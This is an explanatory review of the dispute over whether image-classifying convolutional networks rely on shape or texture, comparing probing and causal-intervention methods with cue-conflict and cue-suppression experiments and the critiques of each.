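# When interpretability and behavioral tests disagree about what a model relies on: the case of shape and texture

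## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a category, such as "cat" or "elephant". Researchers can investigate which properties of the picture the answer depends on through interpretability research, which examines the program's internals, or behavioral testing, which records its answers to specially made pictures. For convolutional neural networks, a widely studied family of classifiers, the two methods have seemed to disagree since 2018. Behavioral tests suggested that these networks recognize objects by texture, such as a cat's fur, while interpretability studies repeatedly found detailed information about shape inside them.

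A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer has many small pattern detectors, called units or neurons, and applies every detector at every position of the image or of the previous layer's output. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and together they form the layer's representation of the image. An output classifier turns the last representation into a score for each category. Training adjusts the detectors until the scores agree with the labels on a large collection of photographs. For most of the networks in this dispute, that collection was ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

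The conflict can arise within a single network design. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten neurons in InceptionV1, a CNN also known as GoogLeNet. Each neuron responds to curves of one orientation and stops responding as the curve rotates away from it, while brightness, color and texture have little effect. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested a GoogLeNet on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 69 percent matched the texture.

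Some of this puzzle comes from different meanings of "shape". Geirhos and colleagues mean the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, mean the flat silhouette. A curve detector finds only a short piece of contour, which is neither. A network could therefore have many curve detectors and still not use the way an object's parts fit together. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) similarly concluded from behavioral tests that CNNs have some access to local shape (the contours of parts) but none to global shape (the overall outline and arrangement). The meaning of "texture" is also unclear. Geirhos and colleagues define it as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so one bottle is an object but a picture packed with bottles is a texture, even though each bottle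 still has a shape.

That answer is incomplete, though. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) could identify with high accuracy which object's shape an image contained from the late layers of networks that mostly classified images by texture.

### The shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis

Geirhos and colleagues named the two positions. Their "shape hypothesis", then common in reviews of the field, is that a CNN combines edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and parts into larger wholes, until it can classify the object. They listed several findings in its favor. Zeiler and Fergus had visualized what excites units in late layers and often saw object parts. Kubilius and colleagues had compared shape perception in people and CNNs and judged it similar. Ritter and colleagues had found that CNNs, like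 children, give shape more weight than color. Geirhos and colleagues also cited evidence from the brain, since CNNs were the best available predictors of activity in the human object-recognition pathway and people recognize objects chiefly by shape.

The "texture hypothesis" is that "object textures are more important than global object shapes for CNN object recognition". The evidence for it was more scattered. CNNs still classified images after researchers destroyed the global shape and kept the texture, but they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and drop the texture. Gatys and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a summary of a CNN's texture information, and it was almost as accurate as the CNN itself. Brendel and Bethge built BagNets, networks that process an image only in small patches and cannot relate distant parts of it. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the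 right ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for ResNet-50, the standard CNN on which it was modeled.

Much of the evidence for shape concerns what a network contains, while much of the evidence for texture concerns what information is enough to do the task, so the two sets of evidence barely overlap. Ritter's comparison was between shape and color and did not include texture. The argument from the brain is indirect, and Geirhos and colleagues cite later work that attributes the networks' success at predicting brain activity largely to their texture representations. BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet without global shape, but not that an ordinary CNN, which can use the whole image, works the same way. The texture hypothesis is also comparative, so it could hold even for a network that represents shape in detail and uses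 it, as long as the network gives texture more weight. Geirhos and colleagues called the two hypotheses contradictory, but this is true only of their strong versions.

### Four meanings of "the model uses shape"

Hermann and colleagues distinguished how much shape information a network represents from how much that information contributes to its decisions. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the cue a network follows when cues conflict from the cue it needs in ordinary pictures. (A cue is a property of the input, such as shape, texture or color, that could inform the answer.) Adding the question of what happens when someone alters a representation directly gives four claims, and a different kind of study tests each.

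| Claim | What researchers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is decodable | Freeze the model and train a probe, a small separate classifier, on a layer's activations | How often the probe names the right shape, compared with chance |
| A representation of shape is causally used | Intervene: remove or replace that representation inside the model and leave everything else alone | The change in the model's output |
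| The model relies on shape | Suppress the cue: damage shape in the images and preserve texture and color as far as possible | The loss of accuracy |
| The model prefers shape | Run a cue-conflict test, with the shape of one class and the texture of another | Shape bias: shape answers divided by shape answers plus texture answers |

Probes and interventions examine a model's representations and require access to its activations, while cue suppression and cue conflict examine its use of cues and require only images and answers. Islam and colleagues objected that the behavioral studies had looked only at the final output and so could not show how much of an object's shape the hidden layers encode. This is a fair objection, but measuring the hidden layers also doesn't show how the output classifier uses them. In one of Islam and colleagues' examples, a network whose training had biased it toward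 shape correctly classified a stylized picture as a bird, yet they could extract only part of the bird's silhouette from its activations. A network can evidently answer by shape without encoding the whole shape.

Of the four claims, decodability asks the least of the model. Information theory makes it easy to see why. One variable X carries information about another variable Y if knowing Y makes X less surprising on average:

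I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Any reduction in surprise counts as information, and almost everything is correlated with something. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but only the information about the streets helps its owner get around.

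Yetman therefore requires more before calling an internal state a representation of something. The state must carry the information, the system must be able to exploit it, doing so must enable robust behavior related to the thing represented, and the state must help cause that behavior. Machine-learning researchers use the word much more loosely, for any pattern of activations, and most of the literature on shape and texture follows them. A reader who expects the philosopher's sense will take "the network represents shape" as a stronger claim than a probe can support. *Use and usability* (2026) describes two ways that stronger claim can fail. A state may hold relevant information in a readable format but have no effect on anything, or later stages may use it as information about something other than what the researcher found.

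*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains that processing cannot add information that a signal has already lost, so a model can use a property only if the property can be extracted from its representations. A failed probe is therefore evidence that the model does not use the property, to the extent that the probe could have detected it. A successful probe does not establish that the model uses the property, because a property can be extractable without being used.

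### A network with an idle unit

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network in which a probe succeeds completely and the representation it reads does nothing. The network takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called i, j and k, and returns their sum. Between input and output sit three hidden units:

- unit A holds i + j
- unit B holds i + j + k
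- unit C holds k

The output is 0 × A + 1 × B + 0 × C, so only B reaches it. With the inputs 2, 3 and 4 the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9.

A probe on unit A recovers i + j without error for every possible input, because it only has to copy the unit's value. A probe on unit C recovers k in the same way. Setting unit A to zero leaves the output at 9, so the network does not compute its output by adding k to the subtotal in unit A, even though the two probe results suggest that it does.

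Geiger and colleagues test explanations of this kind with what they call an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input but replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. Suppose the first input is 1, 2 and 3 and the second is 4, 5 and 6. Unit A holds 3 in the first run and 9 in the second. If the network added k to the subtotal in unit A, replacing the 3 with the 9 would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6.

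Unit B, the only unit that affects the output, is a poor place to look for i + j, because a 9 there is compatible with any subtotal from 0 to 9. Ranking the units by how well a probe could read i + j would put unit A first, even though it has no influence on the output. The network still depends on i and j, since setting both to zero in the original example lowers the output from 9 to 4. So a behavioral test that shows dependence on a cue does not show that the network uses the particular representation a probe has found. Similarly, a researcher who deleted a group of shape neurons from an image classifier and saw no change could not conclude that shape was irrelevant to it, because shape information might reach the output through other neurons.

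The three-unit network is artificial, and it shows only that a feature can be decodable from a network that doesn't use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects real cases. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize. Language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. The paper also describes a complication that the three-unit network is too simple to have. When researchers remove a component from a trained language model, later components sometimes partly compensate, so a small effect may mean that the component was unimportant or that the rest of the model made up for its removal.

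### Preference without reliance, and the reverse

Burgert and colleagues argue that a model may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, because the texture is more salient in the picture, and still depend more on some other cue when it classifies ordinary photographs. A hypothetical classifier shows that this is at least coherent. Suppose it gives each animal 3 points if the texture fits and 2 points if the shape fits, then picks the animal with the highest total. For a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the classifier picks "elephant". It follows texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is zero.

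Suppose the same classifier labels ordinary photographs of cats, foxes and dogs, and that fur fits all three equally well. Each animal gets 3 points for texture, so the 2 points for shape decide the answer. If the shape is scrambled, the classifier can only guess among the three, and its accuracy drops from 100 percent to about 33 percent. It therefore needs shape on these photographs, even though texture always outweighs shape when the two conflict. On photographs of elephants, zebras and leopards, texture alone would identify the right animal, so scrambling the shape would not lower accuracy, even though the shape points still enter every total.

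Reliance in this sense is always defined over a stated set of images, and a figure for one set may not hold for another. Two papers whose titles say that CNNs "are biased towards texture" and "are not biased towards texture" might therefore both report correct measurements.

### Why the distinction matters for new inputs

Which cue a model relies on may make no practical difference on familiar images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. It did very well on test pictures with the same arrangement, but its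 score did not show which rule it had learned. When the stars and moons moved to other positions, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

The paper gives examples with more at stake. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and its predictions depended largely on the rate of pneumonia at each hospital. A language model, BERT, scored above chance at picking out the right line of argument in a dataset because the word "not" helped predict the answer. A probe for signs of pneumonia might well have succeeded on the X-ray classifier without revealing that the classifier relied on which hospital a scan came from.

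A claim about what a model relies on is therefore a prediction about what it will do when cues that used to occur together no longer do. This is equally true of safety claims about current language models. Some evidence suggests that causal findings are the better basis for such predictions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a language model's internal features to predict whether its answers would be correct, on tasks that included symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and following instructions. Their methods, which use features shown to have a causal role in the model's behavior, worked well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they outperformed methods that choose features without regard to their causal role.

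## Tests that put shape and texture in conflict

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape and the fur both indicate a cat, so a correct answer doesn't show which cue a network used. Geirhos and colleagues first tried to separate the two cues by removing one. They collected 160 color photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories (cat, dog, bear, elephant, bird, car, truck, bicycle, boat, airplane, chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). From these they made grayscale copies, solid black silhouettes and line drawings of the edges. Another 48 pictures, three per category, contained only texture.

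People and four CNNs trained on ImageNet recognized almost all the photographs, grayscale copies and texture pictures. The networks were much less accurate than people on silhouettes and fell even further behind on edge drawings. They may have done worse because they need texture, but the unfamiliarity of the pictures could also explain the results. CNNs tend to do badly on any kind of picture that differs greatly from their training images, which in this case included no line drawings, so a network that used shape in photographs might still fail on drawings. Geirhos and colleagues therefore switched to pictures that look more like photographs but contain two contradictory cues.

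### The cue-conflict experiment

They made these pictures by style transfer, which gives one image the texture of another. A program adjusts a new image until its activations in a trained CNN resemble those of the first source picture, which preserves the layout of the object. At the same time, it makes the correlations between the CNN's pattern detectors resemble those of the second source picture. These correlations measure texture because the program computes them over the whole image, so they record which patterns occur together but not where.

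The shapes came from the 160 photographs and the textures from the 48 texture pictures. Before combining them, the researchers replaced every picture that any of the four networks misclassified. They then made five images for each combination of shape category and texture category, for a total of 5 × 16 × 16 = 1,280 images. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and texture categories were the same.

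Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 200, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The noise limits how long the brain can process the image, making the comparison fairer to the CNNs, which process an image in a single pass. Without favoring either cue, the researchers asked participants to click on the category they saw and to guess if unsure, and told them there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers gave the networks the same images and converted their answers from ImageNet's 1,000 categories to the 16, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

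Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shares were:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

One of the images had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 percent and divided nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan.

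Geirhos and colleagues collected 48,560 trials from 97 people across nine experiments, but the 95.9 percent figure comes from ten people, who each saw all 1,280 images. The networks' preference for texture also appeared in deeper, wider and more compact CNNs, and in one trained on a different collection of photographs, Open Images. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with randomly replaced textures raised its shape share from 22 to 81 percent, so the preference is not fixed by the network's design.

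The exact percentages are less stable than the overall pattern. Hermann and colleagues report that Geirhos's group later obtained 25.3 percent for AlexNet and 9.2 percent for VGG-16 when it tested versions built with different software. The two versions of AlexNet differ by almost 18 points, more than the gap between AlexNet and GoogLeNet in the original results.

### Texture on the object alone

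Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, created the conflict more simply. They took silhouettes of 20 animals and 20 manufactured objects and filled each with the surface of something else, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The texture did not extend beyond the object. They showed the images to VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, which could assign any of the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

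The network's first choice matched the shape for 5 of the 40 images, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31. For example, it labeled an airplane with an otter's fur a hatchet, and its next choices were "nail" and "hook". Baker and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the network gave to the shape and texture labels. The texture label had the higher probability for 23 images and the shape label for 17. The shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

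Baker and colleagues suggested several reasons for this difference. Sofas and guitars come in many materials and colors, so training may teach a network to give their texture less weight. An animal's outline changes as it moves, which makes it a less dependable cue. The network also may not have used overall shape for either group, and manufactured objects may have more distinctive local contours.

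When the cues conflicted, VGG-19 usually recognized neither object. The correct shape was on average its 209th choice, although people in pilot tests named the shapes easily. Only nine of its first choices matched either cue. Five of those followed shape, but nine answers are too few to establish a preference in either direction. The experiment is good evidence that shape does not dominate in VGG-19 as it does in people, but weak evidence that texture does. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later article from the same group, therefore overstates the result when it says that the networks "classified based on texture."

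### What the shape-bias ratio leaves out

Baker and colleagues reported how often each cue won and how often neither did. Most later work reports only the shape bias, which as a formula is:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

In one of the tests by Hermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 gave the shape category for 11.7 percent of the conflict images and the texture category for 48.4 percent. The remaining 39.9 percent of its answers matched neither cue. Shape bias excludes those answers, so the network's shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 percent, which is higher than the share of all images for which it named the shape.

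Because the ratio ignores failures, very different networks can have the same score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compare a model that names the shape in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent with a model that reaches 80 and 20 percent. Both have a shape bias of 0.8:

8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8

The first model recognizes neither object in 90 percent of the images, whereas the second always recognizes one of them.

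The ratio can also rise when a network gets no better at recognizing shape. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way with one that had first learned to detect how far an image had been rotated and then had its output classifier trained on ImageNet. The second network's shape bias was higher, at 32.3 percent compared with 21.9 percent, almost entirely because it gave fewer texture answers. Its answers matched the texture on 29.8 percent of the images, compared with 48.2 percent for the first network, and the shape on 14.2 percent, compared with 13.5 percent.

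In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness using a different method. Three training methods that considerably increase shape bias did little or nothing to improve a network's ability to recognize an object from the arrangement of its parts. Hermann and colleagues avoid much of this problem by printing the shape and texture percentages next to the ratio, because readers cannot tell from the ratio alone whether a rise in shape bias is an improvement or a loss.

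Kim and colleagues also object that the test counts only answers from its 16 categories. Suppose an image has the shape of a cat, and a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". The scoring ignores "rabbit", which is not one of the categories, and records "cat", so the network gets credit for a shape that was not its first choice.

This distorts individual answers but has little effect on the overall preference. Kim and colleagues found that ResNet-50's shape bias was 0.22 on the restricted set of labels and 0.19 on all 1,000. AlexNet's was 0.26 on the restricted set and 0.20 on the full one. The restriction made nearly all the CNNs in their comparison look slightly more shape-biased, so it cannot be the source of the texture bias. The exception was InceptionV3, a successor of GoogLeNet, whose shape bias was 0.50 on the restricted set and 0.56 on the full one. A preference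 for texture is therefore common but not universal among CNNs trained on ImageNet.

### Whether the texture is only texture

The scoring matters less if the images do not separate shape from texture. Burgert and colleagues object that the transferred "texture" also includes color, contours and pieces of silhouette. The problem is easiest to see with manufactured objects, many of which can't be identified by their surface alone. For these categories, the texture pictures showed many copies of the object, like the packed bottles mentioned earlier, so an airplane with the texture of clocks has small clocks all over it. A network that answers "clock" may have recognized the shape of a clock face, but the test will still count that as a texture answer.

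Kim and colleagues looked for such leakage in the networks' results. They ranked the categories by how accurately networks identified them in the conflict images, and compared the rankings with those for silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shapes in conflict images correlated with accuracy on edge drawings, but not with accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the textures also correlated somewhat with the measures of shape. The test's shape score thus seems to depend more on local contours than on overall outline, and its texture score seems to include some shape. A comparison across 16 categories can't measure the amount of leakage, but it agrees with what is visible in the pictures.

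Hermann and colleagues point out that style transfer uses the features of a CNN trained on ImageNet, so the test images are not independent of the networks under test. The program transfers the statistics that such a CNN extracts, so this version of a texture might be unusually easy for other CNNs to recognize and unusually hard for people.

### The background

Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole image, including the originally white background, while the shape occupies only part of it. CNNs combine local evidence from all positions, so Burgert and colleagues argue that the texture category has an advantage because texture covers more of the image.

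In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) had already tested this by covering the background of the conflict images with a white mask and increasing its opacity in steps, from fully transparent to solid white. They left the object unchanged.

Tartaglini and colleagues took their measure from research on how children learn words. In those studies, a child hears a made-up name for an object and then decides whether it also fits an object with the same shape or one with the same texture. Tartaglini and colleagues gave each network three images: an anchor, a shape match with a different texture, and a texture match with a different shape. They compared the images' representations in the layer just before the output and counted a shape decision when the anchor was closer to the shape match than to the texture match. This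 method discards no trials, and random choices would give a shape bias of 50 percent.

As the background faded, shape bias rose in every model. The standard ResNet-50 went from about 2 percent with the original background to slightly above 50 percent with a white one. Vision transformers, which relate all patches of an image to one another instead of scanning it with local detectors, reached 70 to 80 percent. The supervised models showed a very similar pattern under the original classification procedure, so the change of measure does not explain the result.

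These results suggest that the background accounts for a large part of the extreme texture bias in the original test, but they do not establish that CNNs generally prefer shape. Even an untrained ResNet-50 had a fairly strong shape bias, probably because the shape match came from the same photograph as the anchor and its outline covered exactly the same pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and all the models still chose shape more often than texture. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, however, shape bias was lower, and some models preferred texture when the objects were large. The standard ResNet-50, the network at the center of the dispute, chose shape only slightly more than half the time, even on a white background.

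A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is consistent with this. They filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, much as Baker and colleagues had done, and the networks' texture bias weakened but remained. Tartaglini and colleagues found a shape bias instead, and they offer a plausible reason for the difference. Filling a silhouette with a cutout erases the contours inside the object and can introduce recognizable parts of another object. A style-transfer image with a white background keeps more of the internal contours, so it gives a network more shape information. The rise in shape bias when texture is confined to the object therefore depends on how the images are made.

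### Whether people could see both cues

The human result of 95.9 percent may partly reflect the response screen, where the icons were silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues and Tartaglini and colleagues both suspect that these icons encouraged people to answer by shape. Someone who noticed both a cat and an elephant in an image would have been looking at outlines when choosing between them.

Geirhos and colleagues had tested the effect of the instructions, but not of the icons. They told ten new participants to ignore texture and answer by shape, and the results were almost identical to those under neutral instructions. They told ten others to ignore shape and answer by texture, who still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people use shape by default and find it extremely difficult to ignore. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names in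 their own experiment, but its images had no conflicting cues, so it did not measure how much the icons had mattered.

The second group's results can also be explained by people's difficulty in identifying the textures. Hermann and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people trying to name the texture chose the right category only 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. Almost everyone had recognized the original texture pictures, so the difficulty must have come from the combined images, because the shape distracted people, style transfer had made the texture hard to identify, or both.

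Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of conflict images, after showing them examples of each category. They named the shape correctly 78 percent of the time and the texture 42 percent of the time. The researchers also measured how far participants agreed with one another, using Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of pairs of answers that agree, and Pₑ is the proportion that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people had used all 16 categories equally often, Pₑ would be 1/16, and these values would mean that two people agreed on the shape about 75 percent of the time and on the texture about 33 percent.

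Style transfer offers no control over how much of each cue ends up in the image, and in some images the texture hides the shape. Kim and colleagues give the example of a bear that is invisible under a texture of clocks. On average, though, the people in their study found shape much easier to identify than texture. By contrast, the average CNN's first choice among all 1,000 labels matched the texture in 21 percent of the images and the shape in 4 percent.

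In the original comparison, therefore, people could identify the shapes much better than the textures, while networks were better at identifying the textures. This is a real difference in what they can recognize in these images, and it may well come from how they recognize objects. But the test does not isolate a preference in the stricter sense, which would be a choice between two cues that the viewer can recognize equally well.

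### From preference to reliance

Much of the original result holds up despite these objections. Geirhos and colleagues had a good reason to use style transfer, because the cleaner alternatives were so unlike photographs that a failure would have been hard to interpret. They screened the source pictures and showed people and networks the same images. They also repeated the test with filled silhouettes, but warned that those results were much harder to interpret. They noted that a substantial fraction of the conflict images "seemed hard to recognise for both humans and CNNs", and plotted how many answers matched either cue.

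Despite the objections to the images, people and networks still respond to them differently. The texture covered the background for the human participants too, and they still answered by shape. Tartaglini and colleagues acknowledge that this discrepancy is unresolved and suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from a textured background. A ResNet-50 that names the texture four times as often as the shape has a marked preference on these images, whatever the reason.

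But Geirhos and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures". This follows only if the preference carries over to ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree. The experiment with the fading background is a strong reason to doubt that it does. A ResNet-50's shape bias went from about 2 percent to just over 50 percent when only the background changed. The network's weights were the same in both measurements, so its dependence on shape in ordinary photographs can't have changed. Shape bias therefore describes a network together with a particular set of images, and doesn't measure that dependence.

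A related gap, which Baker and colleagues called "the latency problem", is that a network may have usable information about shape that a stronger cue overshadows. The stronger cue is always present in a conflict test, so the test cannot show how well the network would do with the weaker cue alone.

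## Tests that remove or isolate one cue

To measure reliance on ordinary photographs, Burgert and colleagues used cue suppression, damaging one cue at a time. They took 800 photographs from ImageNet, 50 for each of the 16 categories in the conflict test, and made four altered versions of every photograph:

- To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the nine squares.
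- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar color. This smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges.
- To suppress color, they converted the image to grayscale.

The images were 224 pixels wide, so a square in the coarse grid is about 75 pixels across and can often hold a whole part of an object. A square in the fine grid is about 37 pixels across, and that grid cuts through many parts.

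Twenty people took part. Each saw every photograph only once, either intact or in one of the altered versions, for 200 milliseconds followed by a noise pattern. They then chose one of 16 written category names or a "not clear" button. For the networks, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels that belong to a category, such as all the breeds of dog, and counted an answer as correct if the right category's total exceeded 0.5. They reported the results as relative accuracy:

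relative accuracy = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on original images

A network that classifies 95 percent of the originals and 76 percent of the filtered copies has a relative accuracy of 0.80.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Color suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
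| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN, and CLIP is a vision transformer that learned to match pictures with captions. The standard ResNet-50 lost 72 percent of its accuracy when the small squares were shuffled, but only about 20 percent when the filter smoothed the texture. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs are "not inherently texture-biased but predominantly rely on local shape features". With modern training, ResNet-50 kept 62 percent of its accuracy under the same shuffle, so its design does not make heavy reliance on local shape inevitable either. Counting each network's top answer, instead of requiring a probability above 0.5, raised the scores somewhat but did not change the order of the four cues.

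The result also held in 88 percent of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where the fine shuffle hurt performance more than the texture filter did. The exceptions included corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, which have unusually distinctive surfaces. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, networks performed best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only color.

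The order changed for other kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections of medical images and five of remote-sensing images, such as aerial views of farmland, and compared the results with those for everyday photographs. The medical networks depended more on color, which helps doctors diagnose skin lesions and stained tissue. The exception was chest X-rays, which have no color. The remote-sensing networks relied on texture more than the other two groups did, probably because farmland and residential areas consist largely of repeated patterns. The design was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the images and the task.

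### What else the transformations change

A loss of accuracy measures reliance on a cue only if the transformation removes that cue and leaves the others intact. Burgert and colleagues checked this with two scores, each equal to 1 for the original image. The texture score combines the variation in brightness within small windows with the amount of fine detail. The shape score compares the edges and brightness gradients of the original and transformed images, position by position. The bilateral filter lowered the texture score to 0.52 and the shape score to 0.80. The 6-by-6 shuffle lowered the shape score to 0.18 and left the texture score at 1.00.

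These figures suggest that the comparison was uneven. The scales for shape and texture are not interchangeable, but the filter left half the texture, while the shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling may also have altered the texture despite its perfect texture score. It creates sharp edges where unrelated squares meet, which adds fine detail, but the formula caps each texture measure at 1, so the score cannot reflect any increase. The windows are only 11 pixels wide, so the score can also miss damage to coarser textures, such as the patches on a giraffe.

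To test whether the artificial edges caused the losses, Burgert and colleagues copied thin strips from the borders of the shuffled squares onto the unshuffled image. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the strips alone and 0.07 with the full shuffle. The strips therefore account for about half the damage in that network, about two thirds in the ResNet-50 with modern training, and only a small part in ConvNeXtV2. Burgert and colleagues rightly say that the edges don't explain the whole effect. The strips also interrupt contours, so some of the damage they do is a real loss of shape. Even so, a large part of the standard network's apparent reliance on local shape may be sensitivity to the artificial grid.

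Modern training may have prepared some networks for this kind of damage. CutMix, a common technique, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and random erasing blanks out a rectangle. The ResNet-50 with modern training was trained with both, while the standard one was trained only on cropped and mirrored photographs. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues compiled, all eight networks trained with CutMix kept at least 44 percent of their accuracy under the 6-by-6 shuffle, and the four trained without it kept at most 42 percent. This does not prove that CutMix caused the difference, because the networks differ in many other ways. But a network trained on images with misplaced rectangles could do well on shuffled squares without relying any less on local shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues list this overlap among their study's limitations.

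The results also depend on the choice of photographs. For most categories, Burgert and colleagues picked the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such photographs probably contain several cues to the right category, so a network can lose one and still succeed. The 16 broad categories also rarely require the fine detail that separates one breed of dog from another. Under texture suppression, average relative accuracy was 0.80 on the selected photographs but 0.62 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so the loss from smoothing the texture nearly doubled. Under local shape suppression, it fell only from 0.28 to 0.24, and local shape still mattered most.

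### Comparing equal amounts of damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, a reply to Burgert and colleagues, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) mainly object that the two treatments are uneven. They argue that a large drop in accuracy can mean either that the network relied heavily on a cue or that the transformation destroyed a lot of information about the category. They therefore compared transformations that destroyed equal amounts of this information, which they estimated without using a neural network.

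Their method describes each image by measurements of its coarse and fine detail in 21 regions. It then finds the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in undamaged photographs. Separability, J, is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is the share of separability that a transformation removes:

SDI = 1 − J(damaged) / J(clean)

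If J falls from 4 to 1, for example, the SDI is 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with a Gaussian blur. To suppress shape, they replaced the shuffle with grid distortion, which stretches and bends the picture without cutting it and so creates no artificial borders. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This reverses the earlier ranking and suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

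Their criticism is sound, but their own comparison has similar weaknesses. Blurring also weakens contours, and in their check of the method it reduced one of the two shape measures to 0.57. Grid distortion leaves the parts of an object connected and in roughly the same order, so a network that depends on how parts fit together might lose little. The SDI is also an imperfect measure of damage. Jiang and colleagues fitted up to 512 dimensions to the same 800 photographs on which they measured the original separability, so some of that separability is probably accidental. Almost any change to the images would reduce that accidental part, even if it removed no information that a network could use. They limit their conclusion to the transformations they evaluated, and it should not be extended to others.

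A third pair of transformations also gives a result unlike that of Burgert and colleagues. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025), Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues removed texture by repeatedly spreading color along edges but hardly across them. To remove shape, they divided each image into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same image. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, correctly classified 99 percent of the originals, 85 percent of the images with scrambled shape and 33 percent of those with texture removed.

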